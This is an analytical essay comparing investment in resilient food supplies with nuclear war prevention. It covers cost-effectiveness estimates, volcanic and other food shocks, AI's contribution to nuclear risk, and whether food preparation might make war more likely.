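Trials of new foods look riskier than advocacy. CEARCH's *Intermediate Report on Abrupt Sunlight Reduction Scenarios* estimated that a pilot study would be 14 times as cost-effective as a top GiveWell charity on average, but had a 53% chance of being less cost-effective than one. A commenter on the report lowered the average to 2.5 times by combining the forecasts of nuclear winter differently.

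### Preventing the war instead

Preparing resilient food might save more lives than working to prevent nuclear war if the war was large enough, even though prevention would also save people from the explosions. Xia's largest war kills 360 million people directly and leaves 5.3 billion without food. For each such war that would otherwise happen, a policy that made it a fifth less likely would save about 1.1 billion lives on average, while preparation that fed 30% of the hungry would save about 1.6 billion. In a war with little soot, these foods would help few people, but prevention would still save everyone the war would have killed.

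Using both approaches would prevent 44% of the famine deaths in the example (1 − 0.8 × 0.7), almost as much as the sum of their separate effects (50%).

Several preventive measures would cost governments little money. Giving leaders longer to decide would reduce the danger from every false alarm, whether or not AI caused it. Limits on AI in early warning would remove only the risk that AI adds there. A crisis channel would help most after an ambiguous attack, such as sabotage of a data centre. The obstacles to these measures are usually political. A president who stopped relying on launch on warning would have to accept that an attack might destroy the country's missile silos. Many limits on AI also need a rival's cooperation, whereas a country can start preparing food without it.

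*Shallow Report on Nuclear War (Arsenal Limitation)* estimates that lobbying for smaller arsenals is about 5,000 times as cost-effective as a GiveWell charity, far above Pinsent's estimate for food. But its author has low confidence in this figure, and quick estimates like it often shrink on closer examination.

Denkenberger and colleagues argue that prevention already receives billions of dollars a year, so extra money for food would achieve more. Most of that money comes from governments. Founders Pledge, an organisation that advises donors, reports a large fall in philanthropic funding for nuclear security, so a private donor may find neglected work in prevention too.

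### Eruptions and other food shocks

Food preparation would be useful even if AI never caused a war. Pinsent puts the yearly chance of a catastrophe that cools the land by at least 1 °C at about 1 in 400, mostly because of volcanoes. *It's time to consider global catastrophic food failures* gives a chance of more than 10% this century to each of three dangers: a large eruption, nuclear war, and the collapse of the Atlantic currents that help to keep Europe warm.

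A volcanic eruption would leave most ports, factories and governments working, so a food plan would be easier to carry out than after a nuclear war. But CEARCH expects most of the harm from cooling to come from events of 1 to 4 °C. In these, trade, cutting waste and feeding people crops meant for animals could make up for much of the lost food, so seaweed farms and protein factories would matter less.

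AI's share of the value of preparing resilient food depends on how much that preparation is worth against smaller shocks. In the survey version of the 2022 model, preparing for sudden 10% falls in the world's harvest is worth about as much as preparing for full-scale nuclear war. If AI accounts for 30% of the risk of nuclear war, its share of the total value is then about 15%. In the expert version, preparing for the smaller shocks adds only about 1% as much value as preparing for nuclear war, so AI's share would be close to 30%.

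### Whether preparation makes war more likely

Pinsent identifies two possible harms of preparing food. Countries that expect to survive a nuclear winter might be less reluctant to use nuclear weapons, and their rivals might interpret the preparations as a plan for war.

Fear of nuclear winter may have restrained leaders in the past. Mikhail Gorbachev, the last Soviet leader, gave studies of nuclear winter as one reason for reducing the Soviet arsenal. Denkenberger and colleagues use this history to estimate how much harm might follow if food preparation reduced the fear:

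1. Expected deaths from nuclear war rose about tenfold, from hundreds of millions to billions, once people learned about nuclear winter.
2. Nuclear arsenals shrank by about 20% before the Cold War ended. This cut the potential damage by only about 10%, because the least important targets went first.
3. Dividing 10% by a rise of about 1,000% gives 0.01, so they expect preparation to lose about 1% of its benefit.

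To allow for uncertainty, the survey version uses an average loss of 4%, while the expert version uses 0.4%.

The calculation is too optimistic if preparing food would remove most of the fear of nuclear winter. Reversing a tenfold rise, which is an increase of 900%, takes a fall of only 90%. If that fall also undid the whole 10% cut in damage, the harm would be closer to 10% than 1%. It is also hard to know how much of the cut came from this fear, because the Soviet Union was running out of money.

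The harm from even a 10% increase in the chance of war would be much smaller than the benefit if preparation worked well. If food prevents a share *x* of all the deaths expected from nuclear war, preparation does net harm only if it raises the chance of war by more than *x* ÷ (1 − *x*). This threshold is 43% if *x* is 30%, but only about 5% if *x* is 5%. People who doubt nuclear winter should therefore worry more that preparation will make war more likely, since they expect food to save fewer lives, while fear of famine may still deter leaders from war.

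In most crises, a food plan would probably have little influence on a leader's decision whether to attack, because it can't protect the capital from retaliation. A food plan is more likely to encourage an attack if the leader believes that AI has found nearly all of an enemy's hidden weapons. Such a leader would fear retaliation less, and nuclear winter might be one of the few remaining reasons not to attack.

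Civil defence offers some evidence about how rivals react to preparations for nuclear war. In the 1970s, some American analysts saw Soviet shelters and evacuation plans as a sign that Moscow thought it could survive and win a nuclear war. The CIA studied the programme in 1978 and doubted that it would embolden Soviet leaders to risk a nuclear attack. Preparations can therefore alarm a rival even if they don't make the country making them more aggressive. Switzerland built shelters for almost its whole population without seeming to threaten anyone, but it had no nuclear weapons.

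Timing also affects how threatening preparations look. During the Berlin crisis of 1961, President Kennedy asked for money for fallout shelters in the same speech in which he announced a military build-up. A nuclear state that suddenly moved seed and bought grain during a crisis could send a similar signal. An open programme that began in quieter years, also prepared for volcanic eruptions and shared its results would look much less threatening. Pinsent thinks broad efforts to protect the food supply are unlikely to cause either harm.
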